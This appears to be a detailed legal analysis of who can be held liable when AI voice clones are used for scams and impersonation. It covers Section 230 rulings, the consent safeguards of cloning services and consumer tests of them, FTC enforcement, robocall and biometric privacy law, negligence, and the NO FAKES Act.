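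The court that hears the case may therefore matter as much as the Act's text. Large platforms often require users to sue them in California, where *CCBill* applies. Section 230 also protects any "user" of an online service, so someone who merely reposts a voice clone made by another person could invoke it.

Section 230's intellectual property exception does not help someone who lost money to a fake advertisement, because a claim for fraud or negligence is not an intellectual property claim in any circuit. That person needs another way to overcome Section 230 immunity.

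### Suing platforms over scam advertisements

The Nashville doctor could use the Act's "reasonably should have known" rule for advertising media against a platform, and a recent case gives some idea of how a court might apply it. Scammers used the name and image of Mike Huckabee, a former governor of Arkansas, in Facebook advertisements for CBD, a cannabis product. Huckabee sued Facebook's owner, Meta, under Arkansas's publicity statute, which covers publishers aware of facts that make a violation apparent.

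The Third Circuit revived his claim in June 2026 because one of the advertisements linked to a page pretending to be a Fox News article. The court thought that his lifelong opposition to marijuana and Facebook's history of carrying similar fake endorsements were not enough on their own. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University and a prominent defender of Section 230, objects in *Scammy Ad Lawsuits Keep Vexing the Courts* that the court never explained how Meta should have known the page was fake. He worries that a duty to check every link would make self-service advertising unworkable. His objection is fair for a new advertisement, but weaker once the impersonated person has complained about it.

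In California, *CCBill* is an obstacle for impersonated people who sue platforms. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and 17 people who had lost money to scammers sued YouTube. The scammers had taken over popular channels and posted altered videos of Wozniak and other famous people, promising to send back double the cryptocurrency that viewers sent. In March 2024 a California appeals court held that Section 230 protected YouTube from most of the claims, because they were based on what YouTube had allowed other people to post. The court left open claims over the verification badges that YouTube had given some of the channels, because a badge is YouTube's own statement (Goldman, *Section 230 Applies to Claims Over Hijacked Accounts (Except Maybe Verified Accounts)*, 2024).

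*Steve Wozniak's Bitcoin Giveaway Lawsuit to go Forward*, from the plaintiffs' lawyers at Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy, correctly describes the ruling as permission to proceed but makes it sound broader than it was. The ruling came from California's Sixth Appellate District, a state court separate from the federal Sixth Circuit. No later ruling appears to have settled whether YouTube is liable.

Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, argued instead that Meta had helped to make the Facebook advertisements in which scammers used his image to sell fake cryptocurrency investments. He said Meta had known about the problem since 2019. According to Midpage's summary of *Andrew Forrest v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), he alleged that Meta's advertising tools, some of which used AI, contributed to the advertisements' content as well as determining who saw them. Meta replied that it was only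 carrying other people's material. In June 2024 a federal judge in California declined to dismiss the case under Section 230 because the two sides disagreed about what the tools had done, so Forrest could pursue claims for negligence and for misuse of his name and likeness.

Bouck v. Meta, a March 2026 ruling in a suit by deceived investors, went further. The plaintiffs had lost money on shares in a Chinese company after seeing investment-group advertisements, one of which appeared to show the television investor Kevin O'Leary. They alleged that Meta's generative AI had helped produce the advertisements, and the judge held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from that claim at this stage. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, thinks this conclusion should worry many company boards. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten,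 call it unprecedented in the Ninth Circuit to treat an advertisement made with a platform's AI tool as the platform's own creation.

Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, reports that the court nevertheless dismissed the case in June because federal securities law overrode the claims. He also reports that in Suddeth v. Meta, another case from March, Section 230 did protect the company because the plaintiffs had complained about how its algorithms spread the advertisements, not about who wrote them.

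In the Ninth Circuit, deceived people can also sue over a platform's contract with its users. The court held in 2024 that Section 230 does not block claims that Meta broke that contract by tolerating scam advertisements (Law360, *Meta Can't Get Section 230 Shield Over Scam Ads At 9th Circ*). A platform that loses on Section 230 also has to keep defending the case for now, because the Ninth Circuit ruled in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that Meta could not appeal immediately when a judge rejected its Section 230 defence. The cost of going to trial may push some platforms to settle.

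### Clones made by the defendant's own software

A company whose software generates a clone has a weaker defence than a platform that hosts one. Section 230 applies only to information from "another" provider, and it defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A customer who types a script into a cloning service supplies the words, but the company's model produces the sound.

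The company could reply that it only converts what customers supply, as a word processor does. In Jones v. Dirty World (2014), the Sixth Circuit held that a website is responsible for a user's post only if it materially contributed to what made the post unlawful. Under that test, the company's immunity may depend on who is suing. In a publicity claim, the unlawful part is the unauthorised imitation of a voice, which the company's software made. In a fraud victim's claim, it is the lie about an arrest, which the fraudster wrote, so the victim would have to argue that the voice was part of the lie because it was a false statement about who was calling. That is a good argument, but no appeals court seems to have considered it.

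| Defendant | Who made the clone or model? | Likely effect of Section 230 on a publicity claim |
|---|---|---|
| Platform hosting a user's fake song | The user | Blocks the claim under *CCBill*, but not under *Hepp* |
| Website hosting voice models that its users trained | The users | Same, even for a claim under the tool clause |
| Cloning service working from a customer's sample and script | The company's software, using the customer's material | Probably no protection, though the company can argue that it only converts material |
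| Company selling voices from its own library | The company | No protection |
| Developer of a downloadable model of one person's voice | The developer | No protection for releasing its own model |

Suno has a similar problem in the suit brought by Presley's rights holders. The case is in California, so *CCBill* would defeat the claim under Tennessee's Act if the Elvis-like vocals counted as a user's content. But the user allegedly supplied only lyrics containing Presley's name, and Suno's model generated the vocals.

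## How far cloning services could prevent misuse

A cloning service that cannot rely on Section 230 may have to explain in court why it did not stop a customer's fraud. Its answer will depend on which precautions were available, what they cost, and whether the fraudster could easily have used other software. Consumer groups have tested some of the precautions, but there is little evidence on their cost, and nobody seems to have measured how many fraudsters would switch to other software.

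### Consumer Reports' test of six products

In March 2025 Consumer Reports published an assessment of six voice-cloning products. It chose companies whose tools were free or cheap and whose safeguards differed. Its researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice with each product from publicly available audio, much as a scammer might use a video from social media. Brookman told senators that they easily succeeded with four of the six. The prices below come from an NBC News story carried by NBC Miami.

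| Product | Proof that the speaker agreed | What the customer had to supply |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Ticked box or similar statement | $5 payment |
| Lovo | Ticked box or similar statement | Only a name, an email address or both |
| PlayHT | Ticked box or similar statement | Only a name, an email address or both |
| Speechify | Ticked box or similar statement | Only a name, an email address or both |
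| Descript | Recorded consent statement | Only a name, an email address or both |
| Resemble AI | Recording made in real time | $1 payment |

The researchers also got past Resemble AI's check, although the resulting clone was not "compelling", according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Descript's check was the strongest of the six, but Consumer Reports warned that a determined user could defeat it too.

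Consumer Reports sent the companies questions in November 2024. Several defended their practices, according to The Register's Claburn, but not all replied. ElevenLabs listed customer screening, a voice-verification test, signed labels in its audio files and a block on the voices of hundreds of public figures (Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*). None of these measures had stopped the researchers from cloning an ordinary employee's voice. Resemble AI told NBC News that it had "robust safeguards".

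Six products are too few to describe a whole industry, especially since Consumer Reports picked them for their differences. But in an earlier test of eight services, in 2024, the news outlet Proof also found that most made little or no attempt to confirm consent.

### Newer evidence from 2026

No one appears to have repeated the six-product comparison. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), the document behind its July request to regulators, is the closest thing to a newer test, but it covers only Speechify. The testers cloned the voices of one public figure and one private person, then had the software read several known scam messages, including one from a frightened grandchild who needed $5,000 for bail. Speechify produced them all without a warning, some in what the testers called a "breathless, panicked voice". It also produced the message from the New Hampshire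 robocall in a copy of Biden's voice.

By then Speechify was asking customers to read a script aloud as well as tick a box, but the testers found that reading the script did not confirm consent either. The complaint is an advocate's account and does not include Speechify's side. The testers published several of their prompts, so regulators could repeat the test.

ElevenLabs lists many more precautions. On its *Safety* web page, as of November 2026, the company says it vets customers at sign-up, blocks celebrity and other "high risk" voices, and monitors its service with software and human reviewers. It bans serious or persistent violators and reports crimes to the police. It admits that no safety system is perfect.

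Outsiders cannot tell how well these precautions work. In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and the video company VEED, in letters published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026). She asked ElevenLabs how many users it had banned for scams, how many attempts to clone a blocked voice it had detected, and what share it had stopped in time. ElevenLabs gives no such figures on its safety page.

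### Checking that the speaker agreed

A spoken consent statement probably does the most to protect an ordinary person. The service displays an unpredictable sentence, and the speaker reads it aloud. Speech-recognition software compares the words with the script. Speaker-recognition software converts the statement and the uploaded sample into lists of numbers, like the embeddings used in cloning, and measures how similar they are. A good system also checks for signs of a live speaker.

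A scammer who has only a student's online videos cannot easily provide such a statement. The check protects students and film stars equally, because it compares the statement with the sample without identifying the speaker. But it can fail, as the tests showed, and it does not prove that the speaker understood what would happen to the recording. The actors in the Lovo case recorded their voices willingly because, they allege, the company misled them about the purpose. A script that mentioned cloning would have warned them.

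ElevenLabs has a check of this kind, called voiceCAPTCHA. In 2025 the company said it ensured that users of its "high-fidelity" cloning tool could copy only their own voices. On its current safety page, it likewise mentions verification only for that tool, Professional Voice Cloning. A scammer may not need that tool, because the clones that usually fooled listeners in the experiment by Barrington and colleagues were made with ElevenLabs' cheaper instant service.

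### Blocked voices, text filters and customer checks

A list of blocked voices protects famous people. The cloning company stores a numerical profile of each listed voice, compares every new sample with those profiles and refuses close matches. Such a list would not have protected the Pikesville principal or the grandson in Memphis, because no company would have thought to include them.

Making the list longer would not solve this. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. With 500 voices on the list, about one honest customer in 200 would get a false match, but with a million, the average honest customer would match ten strangers. Everyone on the list would also have to trust the company with a profile of their voice.

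In May 2024, some of the most popular tools still let users impersonate political leaders despite their guardrails, according to Michigan Public's *It’s quick and easy to clone famous politicians’ voices, despite safeguards* (2024). A list that successfully blocks famous people's voices will also block parodies such as the Kamala Harris video. A private company is free to refuse parodies, but a law requiring it to refuse them could face a First Amendment challenge.

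Text filters protect ordinary people too, because they check what the voice will say rather than whose voice it is. Consumer Reports recommends that companies automatically block phrases common in scams. But honest customers use the same words, for example to narrate a novel in which someone begs for bail money. Suppose one script in 1,000 is a scam, and a filter catches 90% of the scams but wrongly flags 1% of honest scripts. In a million scripts, it would catch 900 scams and flag 9,990 honest ones. A company could accept this many false flags if each led only to a question or a quick review, but not if each closed the customer's account.

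Filters are also harder to apply to live calls. Hassan's letters cite researchers at the security firm NCC Group, who found that people with limited money and technical skill can now convert their speech into someone else's voice in real time. The cloning company would have no script to check in advance and would have to analyse the conversation as it happened.

Identity and payment checks make customers easier to find, which is why Consumer Reports wants companies to collect credit card details. These checks do not screen the voice or the words. They might discourage an angry colleague who expects the police to ask questions, but are less likely to discourage an organised gang abroad, which may have access to stolen cards and identities.

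### Watermarks and records

A watermark is a pattern that software adds to a sound, too faint for people to hear but detectable by a program. *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google's SynthID* (Sood, 2026) reported in June that ElevenLabs was embedding Google's watermark in its audio. ElevenLabs also supports C2PA, a standard for attaching a signed record of a file's origin, and offers a public program that estimates whether ElevenLabs software made a clip.

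These tools help once someone has a recording and thinks to test it. They might have helped the principal in Pikesville if whoever made the recording used a service that marked its output. They would not have helped the grandmother in Memphis during the call, because a phone carries the sound but not the file with its signed record, and she had no detector. People may also wrongly assume that a clip without a watermark is genuine.

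Records help investigators identify the customer who made a clip. ElevenLabs says it can trace generated audio to the account that made it. Its *Prohibited Use Policy*, updated in October 2026, lets the company disclose information to the police and links to a form for people who believe someone has used their voice without consent. The form is one of the few measures that someone whose voice was cloned can start without being a customer.

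Tracing can stop later calls and identify someone for the victim to sue, but it can't stop the first call. It usually requires a recording, which victims of scam calls rarely have. If the cloning service stores scripts, it might instead search them for words the victim remembers. But storing every script would reduce customers' privacy, particularly for someone who uses a synthetic voice for all their private conversations.

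### The cost to honest users and small companies

A strict rule that speakers must consent by reading a new sentence aloud would shut out scammers, but also some of the people with the best reasons to clone a voice. ElevenLabs says its technology restores the voices of people who lost their speech through illness or accident. Someone in that position cannot read the sentence and may have only old family videos as recordings of their voice.

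A company could make an exception and have an employee review these requests, perhaps with a letter from a doctor. Consumer Reports suggests that companies consider supervising cloning in general instead of offering it as a do-it-yourself product. Supervision would be slow and expensive for every audiobook narrator, but more manageable for a small group of patients. Reading a script could also be awkward for people who find reading difficult. Cliff Weitzman started Speechify partly to help with his own dyslexia, and users with dyslexia might prefer to hear a sentence and repeat it.

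Little is known about what the safeguards cost. The Consumer Federation of America calls basic identity checks "commercially affordable" and says better verification would not cost Speechify much, but its main evidence is a pricing guide from a company that sells identity checks. Better evidence comes from the Consumer Reports test, in which Resemble AI charged $1 for a custom clone and Descript charged nothing, yet both had some form of consent check. The checks therefore probably cost little per clone, although a new company would also have to buy or build the system.

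ElevenLabs can pay a team of human moderators, but a company as small as Lovo probably could not. A rule that required round-the-clock human review would favour the largest companies, as the EFF fears. Automated consent checks and basic records would be much easier for a small company to afford.

### Downloadable models

These safeguards don't work the same way once a developer publishes a model such as ZONOS3-Mini, whose clones nearly match those of the paid services. The developer has no user accounts to suspend. It can add a consent check or a watermark, but users can change the software.

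The developer's best chance to prevent misuse comes before release. Claburn reported in 2025 that Microsoft had decided not to release its VALL-E 2 voice system publicly because of the risk of impersonation, and that OpenAI had limited access to its Voice Engine. A developer could also publish a model with a fixed set of consenting voices and withhold the speaker encoder, so users could not easily add new voices. Researchers would lose a useful tool, and other people might build a replacement, but copying a stranger's voice would take more skill.

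Websites that host models also have some control. In July 2026 Senator Hassan pressed Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, over sexual deepfakes, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses AI Model Platform on Need to Combat Nonconsensual Deepfakes*. A site could fairly easily remove a voice model named after a singer, but removing a general-purpose model would inconvenience many honest users and would not affect copies already downloaded.

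The effect of these models on a duty of care depends on how many fraudsters would use them. In the earlier example, a consent check costs $1 per clone and saves an average of $1.50. If a share *s* of the fraudsters it turns away succeed with other software, the saving falls to $1.50 × (1 − *s*), which is less than the check's cost once *s* exceeds one third. If the check costs 10 cents, it remains worthwhile until *s* reaches about 93%.

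Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports assessment, accepts that open-source software complicates prevention but still thinks American companies should do better. If the checks are inexpensive, they are worth adding even if they stop only some misuse. The magician who made the Biden recording used a commercial service, and some people like him would probably give up if easy-to-use services blocked their requests, though organised gangs have more reason to learn another method.

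### What a court could reasonably expect

A court could most easily fault a general-purpose service for cloning a stranger's voice with only a ticked box as proof of permission. Competitors were already asking for more proof in early 2025, the cost per clone seems low, and consumer groups had publicly warned about this kind of misuse. The court could accept another form of proof for patients. It could also expect the company to keep records linking clips to accounts, act on complaints and test whether its safeguards work. Presenting an ineffective check as real protection could create a separate problem, because the Consumer Federation of America argues that this deceives customers.

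A company would be harder to fault for a filter that missed an unusual script or a blocked list that left out a private person. Watermarks and payment checks are an intermediate case. It is reasonable to expect them of a large service, but the grandmother could not blame her loss on a missing watermark, because a watermark would not have stopped her from sending the money.

Before she could sue a toolmaker, she would also have to find out whose software the caller used. A company that keeps no records is harder to connect to a fraud, so a duty enforced only through lawsuits could reward companies for knowing less about their customers. A legislature could avoid this by requiring services to keep records for a limited time.

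Even if every American service took all these precautions, fraudsters could still use downloadable models, foreign services or human actors. Many scams also do not require a particular person's voice. A caller posing as a tax official can use a stock voice, and a romance scammer might use one of the "hundreds of high quality flirty AI voices" that ElevenLabs advertises, according to Hassan's letter to the company. A consent check would not affect either scammer, because neither has cloned anybody's voice.

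## Other legal routes to toolmakers, and the federal bill

Tennessee's tool clause probably doesn't cover general-purpose voice-cloning services, but laws other than publicity law could in principle apply to one whose software copied a voice for a scam. Federal regulators can act against unfair business practices, Illinois lets people sue companies that collect their voiceprints without written consent, and people harmed by a company's carelessness can try to sue for negligence. None of these routes appears to have led to a court ruling against such a service over a scam call.

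### Unfair practices and the Rytr reversal

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Only the FTC can enforce it, so neither the person whose voice was cloned nor the person deceived by the clone can sue under it. To prove a practice unfair, the FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it.

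The FTC has used this test against a company whose customers committed the fraud. A website called Qchex let people create and send cheques without properly checking that they controlled the bank account, and fraudsters used it to draw on strangers' accounts. In FTC v. Neovi (2010), the Ninth Circuit held the company liable for its own unfair conduct because it had produced and delivered the cheques despite having good reason to know about the fraud. A cloning service similarly produces the audio that deceives the victim. But the FTC could show that Qchex's customers had written more than $400 million in cheques from accounts that the company later froze for fraud, and nobody has published comparable figures for a cloning company.

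The consumer groups' complaint about Speechify asks the FTC to use this power. But since President Biden's appointees left, the agency has taken a narrower view of AI companies' duties to the public, most clearly in the case of Rytr, an AI writing service. The FTC's 2024 complaint accused Rytr of both deception and unfairness. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, and the agency thought the review tool's "likely only use" was to help subscribers post fake reviews. The resulting order banned Rytr from selling any such tool for 20 years.

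Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, dissented. He argued that the tool had lawful as well as unlawful uses and that nobody had alleged Rytr knew of any deception (Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*). The commission adopted his view 2-0 in December 2025. It concluded in its *Rytr Order* that Rytr had not broken the law and that the ban therefore burdened AI innovation without helping consumers.

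Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) explains that the FTC now recognises three situations in which a supplier is liable for giving others the means to deceive. A supplier is liable if it provides deceptive marketing material, offers something inherently deceptive, or knows or has reason to know that its customer will use the product to deceive people. A general-purpose cloning service has too many honest uses to count as inherently deceptive. The FTC would have a better case if the company had received complaints about a particular customer and kept serving that customer. It could also argue that a script in which a frightened grandchild begs for bail money gives the company reason to know about the deception, although the company could reply that no employee reads the scripts.

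The agency still pursues other businesses that help scammers. In *Remarks for Venable Ad Law Symposium* (Mufarrige, 2026), an FTC official cited a case against Paddle, a payment company that agreed to pay $5 million over allegations that it facilitated deceptive tech-support schemes. But Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* finds that the FTC has largely stopped bringing cases against AI companies over what their products can do. A future commission could return to the earlier approach, since the agency chose to reverse its position on Rytr and was not forced to by a court.

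A May 2026 case may help clarify what counts as consent. Several companies had claimed to sell advertising based on conversations overheard by people's devices. The service did not work as advertised, but the FTC said that clicking through mandatory terms would not have been adequate consent to use voice data from inside people's homes, according to LexBlog. If that is right, a box ticked by someone else is poor evidence that a person agreed to have their voice cloned.

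### The rule against impersonation

The FTC also has an impersonation rule, which took effect in April 2024 and makes it easier for the agency to seek refunds and civil penalties. The final rule, in FTC (2024), covers only the impersonation of businesses and government bodies, not of individuals.

The FTC proposed filling that gap on the day it published the rule. Its *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) would have banned impersonating individuals and made suppliers liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that customers would use their goods or services for illegal impersonation. A cloning company could have violated the proposed rule even if it hadn't built its product around a particular person.

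Technology companies and their allies objected mainly to the part about suppliers. The trade groups TechNet and the Consumer Technology Association argued that it might require companies to police misuse and discourage them from making useful products. The Abundance Institute, a pro-technology nonprofit, said the FTC had not identified a single supplier that had itself passed on a false statement. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected to the "reason to know" standard but supported a ban on impersonating individuals.

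In December 2024 the FTC decided not to proceed with supplier liability "at this time", according to its hearing notice (2024). It had already left a similar provision out of the original rule. It continued to consider the proposed ban on impersonating individuals and held a hearing on it in January 2025. That hearing is the latest step listed in Truth in Advertising's *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*, and the agency does not appear to have adopted the ban since. The ban would make it easier for the FTC to pursue the caller, but not the company that supplied the voice.

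### Robocall consent

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which the New Hampshire voters used, lets the deceived person herself sue. Callers generally need consent to phone a mobile with an artificial or prerecorded voice. If the scammer called the Memphis grandmother's mobile and played a clone of her grandson, she could claim $500, or up to $1,500 if he broke the law willfully. She would not need to prove how much she lost, but she would still have to find him.

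The FCC ruled in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, but federal trial judges do not have to follow the agency's interpretation after the Supreme Court's decision in McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson (2025). Most judges would probably still call a cloned voice artificial. The question is harder when a scammer speaks live through software that changes his voice, because a person is taking part in the conversation rather than a machine playing a message.

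The Act is little use against toolmakers because it applies to whoever makes the call, and a company that only supplies an audio file does not make one. A company that sells an automated calling service with a cloned voice is more likely to be liable, particularly if it helps choose whom to call. After the Biden robocall, the FCC acted against Steve Kramer and a phone company but not ElevenLabs.

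### Voiceprints and biometric privacy

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act may offer an ordinary person whose voice is cloned the best claim against a general-purpose service. Before collecting someone's voiceprint, a company must explain in writing what it is doing and get a written release. The person can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, plus attorney's fees. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in Rosenbach v. Six Flags (2019) that a claimant need not prove any harm beyond the violation itself. Under a 2024 amendment, a person can recover only once when a company repeats the same kind of collection.

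When the scammer uploaded the grandson's video, the cloning company's software converted his voice into a list of numbers, and he never signed a release. If he lived in Chicago instead of Tennessee, he would not have to show that the call was public, that his voice had a market price or that the company knew about the fraud.

The company would probably argue that the list is not a voiceprint, a word the statute does not define, because the company uses the numbers to generate speech, not to identify anyone. In Zellmer v. Meta (2024), the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar claim over measurements of faces in Facebook photographs because those measurements could not identify the man who sued. The law seems more likely to cover a speaker embedding, since speaker-recognition software compares similar lists to tell people apart. The company could also argue that the scammer collected the voice,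 but the company's software made the measurements.

Musicians have brought biometric claims against Suno in the *Isbell* and *Woulard* cases, but those concern recordings that Suno allegedly gathered itself. A similar claim over a customer's upload would extend the law to recordings the company did not gather, and would help only people whose case has a strong enough connection to Illinois. Texas also protects voiceprints, but only its attorney general can enforce that law.

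Biometric privacy law could discourage some useful safeguards. A service that compares uploads with a list of blocked voices has to measure every uploaded voice, including those of people who have not consented in writing. The service could then be liable for running a check that would have protected them. Illinois could avoid this by exempting fraud checks as long as the company deletes the measurements immediately and uses them for nothing else.

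### Negligence and the user's crime

The deceived person can sue for negligence, and the claim could cover her whole loss. In Tennessee, she would have to persuade a court that the cloning company owed her a duty of care. Courts there weigh how foreseeable and serious the harm was against the burden of preventing it. The state's Supreme Court applied this test in McClung v. Delta Square (1996), after a man abducted a woman from a shopping centre's car park in Memphis and later killed her. The court held that a business can have a duty to protect customers from criminals when it has reason to expect crime on its premises.

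Scammers' use of cloned voices is foreseeable in this general sense. Consumer groups have published tests of the products and warned some of the companies. But the grandmother has no relationship with the cloning company, whereas the woman in Memphis was a customer of the shopping centre. Courts are more willing to impose a duty to strangers on a defendant whose own conduct created the danger than on one that only failed to protect them. The grandmother would therefore emphasise that the company generated the voice she heard.

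The company would reply that the scammer caused the loss by choosing to commit a crime. Tennessee courts do not treat that as a complete defense. In McClenahan v. Cooley (1991), a man left his keys in his car, and a thief stole it and had a fatal crash while fleeing from police. The state's Supreme Court held that a jury could find the owner partly responsible, because a later crime does not necessarily excuse someone who should have foreseen it. A jury might likewise find a cloning service partly responsible if it had no real consent check. The grandmother would still have to prove that the scammer used that company's software and that a reasonable check would have stopped him.

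Her loss was purely financial, which would defeat many negligence claims elsewhere. But in Commercial Painting v. Weitz (2023), Tennessee's Supreme Court limited the main rule against recovering such losses to cases about defective products. A judge could still decide that a company does not owe a duty to everyone who might lose money because of its customers' lies.

Product liability would be a poor fit for her for the same reason. It makes manufacturers responsible for dangerous designs or missing warnings, often without proof of carelessness. But Tennessee's statute covers injury, death and property damage, and defines a product as a tangible object or goods, which may exclude an online service. Some courts have been more flexible about software. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims over the design of the Character.AI chatbot app after her son's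 suicide. That case concerned a death, so it offers little help to someone who lost $9,000.

No court appears to have held a voice-cloning company liable for negligence or a defective product because of a scam call. This is partly because a lawyer would need experts on speech software and probably years of litigation to recover only one family's savings. A class action would be hard to organise, since each victim heard a different voice and a different story.

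### Direct duties under state law

A legislature can avoid arguments about duty by specifying what companies have to do. California's AI Transparency Act, which takes effect on August 2, 2026, applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They have to put hidden markings in the audio, images and video their systems generate, and offer a free tool for detecting the markings. Government lawyers can seek $5,000 per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation, but private people cannot sue under the Act.

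These duties could apply to a large general-purpose cloning service regardless of its primary purpose. But they do not require the service to check that a speaker agreed, and smaller companies are exempt.

| Legal route | Who can use it | What they must prove | Use against voice-cloning companies so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 | FTC | An unfair or deceptive practice | Request to investigate Speechify |
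| Federal robocall law | The person called, state attorneys general and the FCC | An artificial voice used without consent, and that the defendant made the call | Not used against ElevenLabs over the Biden call |
| Illinois biometric law | The cloned person | Collection of a voiceprint without a written release | Claims against Suno over singers' voices |
| Negligence | The deceived person, and perhaps the cloned person | Duty, carelessness, causation and loss | No known ruling over a scam call |
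| California's AI Transparency Act | State and local government lawyers | Missing markings or detection tool | No known case |

Existing laws can therefore apply to toolmakers, but those that fit scams best either depend on regulators or remain untested. Congress has been considering a different approach, centred on the person whose voice is copied.

### The right in the NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act of 2026 is the fourth version of the bill in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). Senators introduced it on May 20 as S. 4591, alongside a House version, H.R. 8915. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by a unanimous voice vote on June 18, as Donaldson (2026) reports, and replaced the original text with an amended version. This section describes the amended version, which appears in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026).

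The bill would give every individual, famous or not, the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. A digital replica must be newly created, computer-generated, "highly realistic" and readily identifiable as that person. Unlike Tennessee's definition, this excludes human imitators, so the Cash trust could not have used the federal right against Coca-Cola over a tribute singer.

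A living person could license the right but not sell it outright or lose it in bankruptcy. A licence could last at most ten years, or five for a child, and would have to describe the intended uses. The right would last ten years after death, and heirs who could show continued public use could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after death. Presley died in 1977, so the right could last until 2047 in his case, whereas Tennessee sets no final limit while commercial use continues.

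The federal bill would make it unlawful to publish an unauthorised replica even without a commercial purpose. It covers the "public display, distribution, transmission, or communication" of a replica, and "public" seems to apply to all four acts. The Memphis grandson would therefore have an even weaker claim over one private phone call than he has under Tennessee's publication clause. His grandmother would have no claim, because only the person imitated, a parent or guardian, or a rights holder such as a record company could sue.

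People who share a fake believing it is genuine would be safer under the bill than under Tennessee law. Most defendants would be liable only if they knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that the material was an unauthorised digital replica. The Pikesville teachers could say that they thought the recording was real. The bill would not apply to a genuine secret recording unless someone had materially altered it.

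### Which toolmakers the bill would cover

The federal clause on products is similar to Tennessee's tool clause but gives a claimant three ways to show what a product is for.

| | Tennessee's tool clause | NO FAKES Act |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "primary purpose or function" | "primarily designed" to make the replicas, has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" besides making them, or marketed for making them |
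| Whose voice | A "particular, identifiable" individual | "a specifically identified individual or individuals" |
| Permission | Matters only to what the supplier knew | Part of the purpose test: the replicas must be unauthorised |
| Availability | No requirement that the tool be public | Offered "to the public" |
| Knowledge | That the person did not authorise making the voice available | That the product meets the bill's definition, or deliberate avoidance of that knowledge; hosting platforms need a formal notice or court order |
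| Minimum award | None | $5,000 against an individual and $25,000 against most companies, per product |

The marketing test would close a gap in Tennessee's law. A company that advertised its general-purpose software as a way to make unauthorised clones of Taylor Swift could be liable even if most customers used it to narrate books. The words "individual or individuals" would also make clear that a website cannot avoid liability by offering thousands of singers' voices instead of one. The bill denies the protections for hosting services to websites whose primary function is to offer such products.

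"Specifically identified" is narrower than "identifiable". Lovo's customers could buy a voice called "Kyle Snow", which listeners could identify as Paul Lehrman's although the product did not name him. Lovo could therefore argue that it had not specifically identified anyone. Lehrman could answer that the company knew whose recordings it had used. He might also have a claim over replicas that Lovo itself published.

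The most important provision for general-purpose services is a safe harbour, which protects companies from liability. A company would not be "directly or secondarily liable" for the publication of a replica merely because it supplied the product that made the replica, unless the product itself met one of the three tests. This would protect ElevenLabs when a customer published a fake, and Zyphra when someone did so using its downloadable model.

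The bill's safe harbour has no exception for a supplier that knows what a customer is doing, whereas Illinois's publicity statute can make such a supplier liable for continuing to help. The safe harbour applies only to claims under the bill, so it would not stop a negligence suit or an FTC investigation. The bill does not require consent checks or records. Blackburn has presented it as a defence against scammers, but it would impose almost no duties on the services they are most likely to use.

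### Removing fakes and recovering damages

The bill would help most when a fake is online and the person imitated can find it. She could send a notice to the platform's designated agent, identifying herself, the recording and where it appears. The platform would have to remove the recording "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible" to keep its protection from liability. Platforms built mainly around user uploads would also have to remove later copies that matched the file's digital fingerprint. A new clone reading the same script would have a different fingerprint, so she would need to send another notice.

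The person who posted the recording could send a counter-notice, but it would have to include a signature witnessed in person by a notary, contact details that the platform would pass on, and a statement under penalty of perjury. The platform could then restore the material after at least 14 days, unless the imitated person filed a lawsuit. These requirements would deter fraudsters, who do not want to give their names, but also anonymous parodists. The two-week wait is also long for a joke about an election.

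Anyone who sent a false notice could owe at least $25,000 per notice, and sending one without considering the exemptions in good faith would count as a knowing falsehood. This would give platforms and speakers some protection against a politician who tries to remove a genuine recording. The bill would also let a claimant who hasn't filed a lawsuit ask a court clerk to order a platform to identify who posted a fake.

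The bill would improve the law for private people mainly by setting minimum awards. An individual who published a fake would owe the greater of $5,000 per work or the claimant's actual damages plus any profits from the fake. Most companies would owe at least $25,000. A platform that made no good-faith effort to follow the removal rules could owe up to $750,000 per work. A winning claimant would recover attorney's fees, and a court could add punitive damages for willful violations.

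The Pikesville principal could therefore have claimed $5,000 and his legal costs from Dazhon Darien without proving that his voice had commercial value. Biden could probably have claimed only one $5,000 minimum from Kramer for the robocall, because the sum depends on the number of works, not the number of listeners. Each of the three voters won more than that under the robocall laws.

The bill's exemptions cover news, documentaries, commentary, scholarship, satire, parody and negligible uses. Most of them apply without a separate finding that the First Amendment protects the use, which Tennessee's exemptions require. But commentary, satire and parody have to be "bona fide" and consistent with "the public interest", and judges could disagree about what those terms mean. A disclaimer that a clone is artificial would not be a defence on its own. The bill also protects a person who accidentally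 creates a voice that resembles someone else's, if that someone has no public recognition or their voice has no commercial value.

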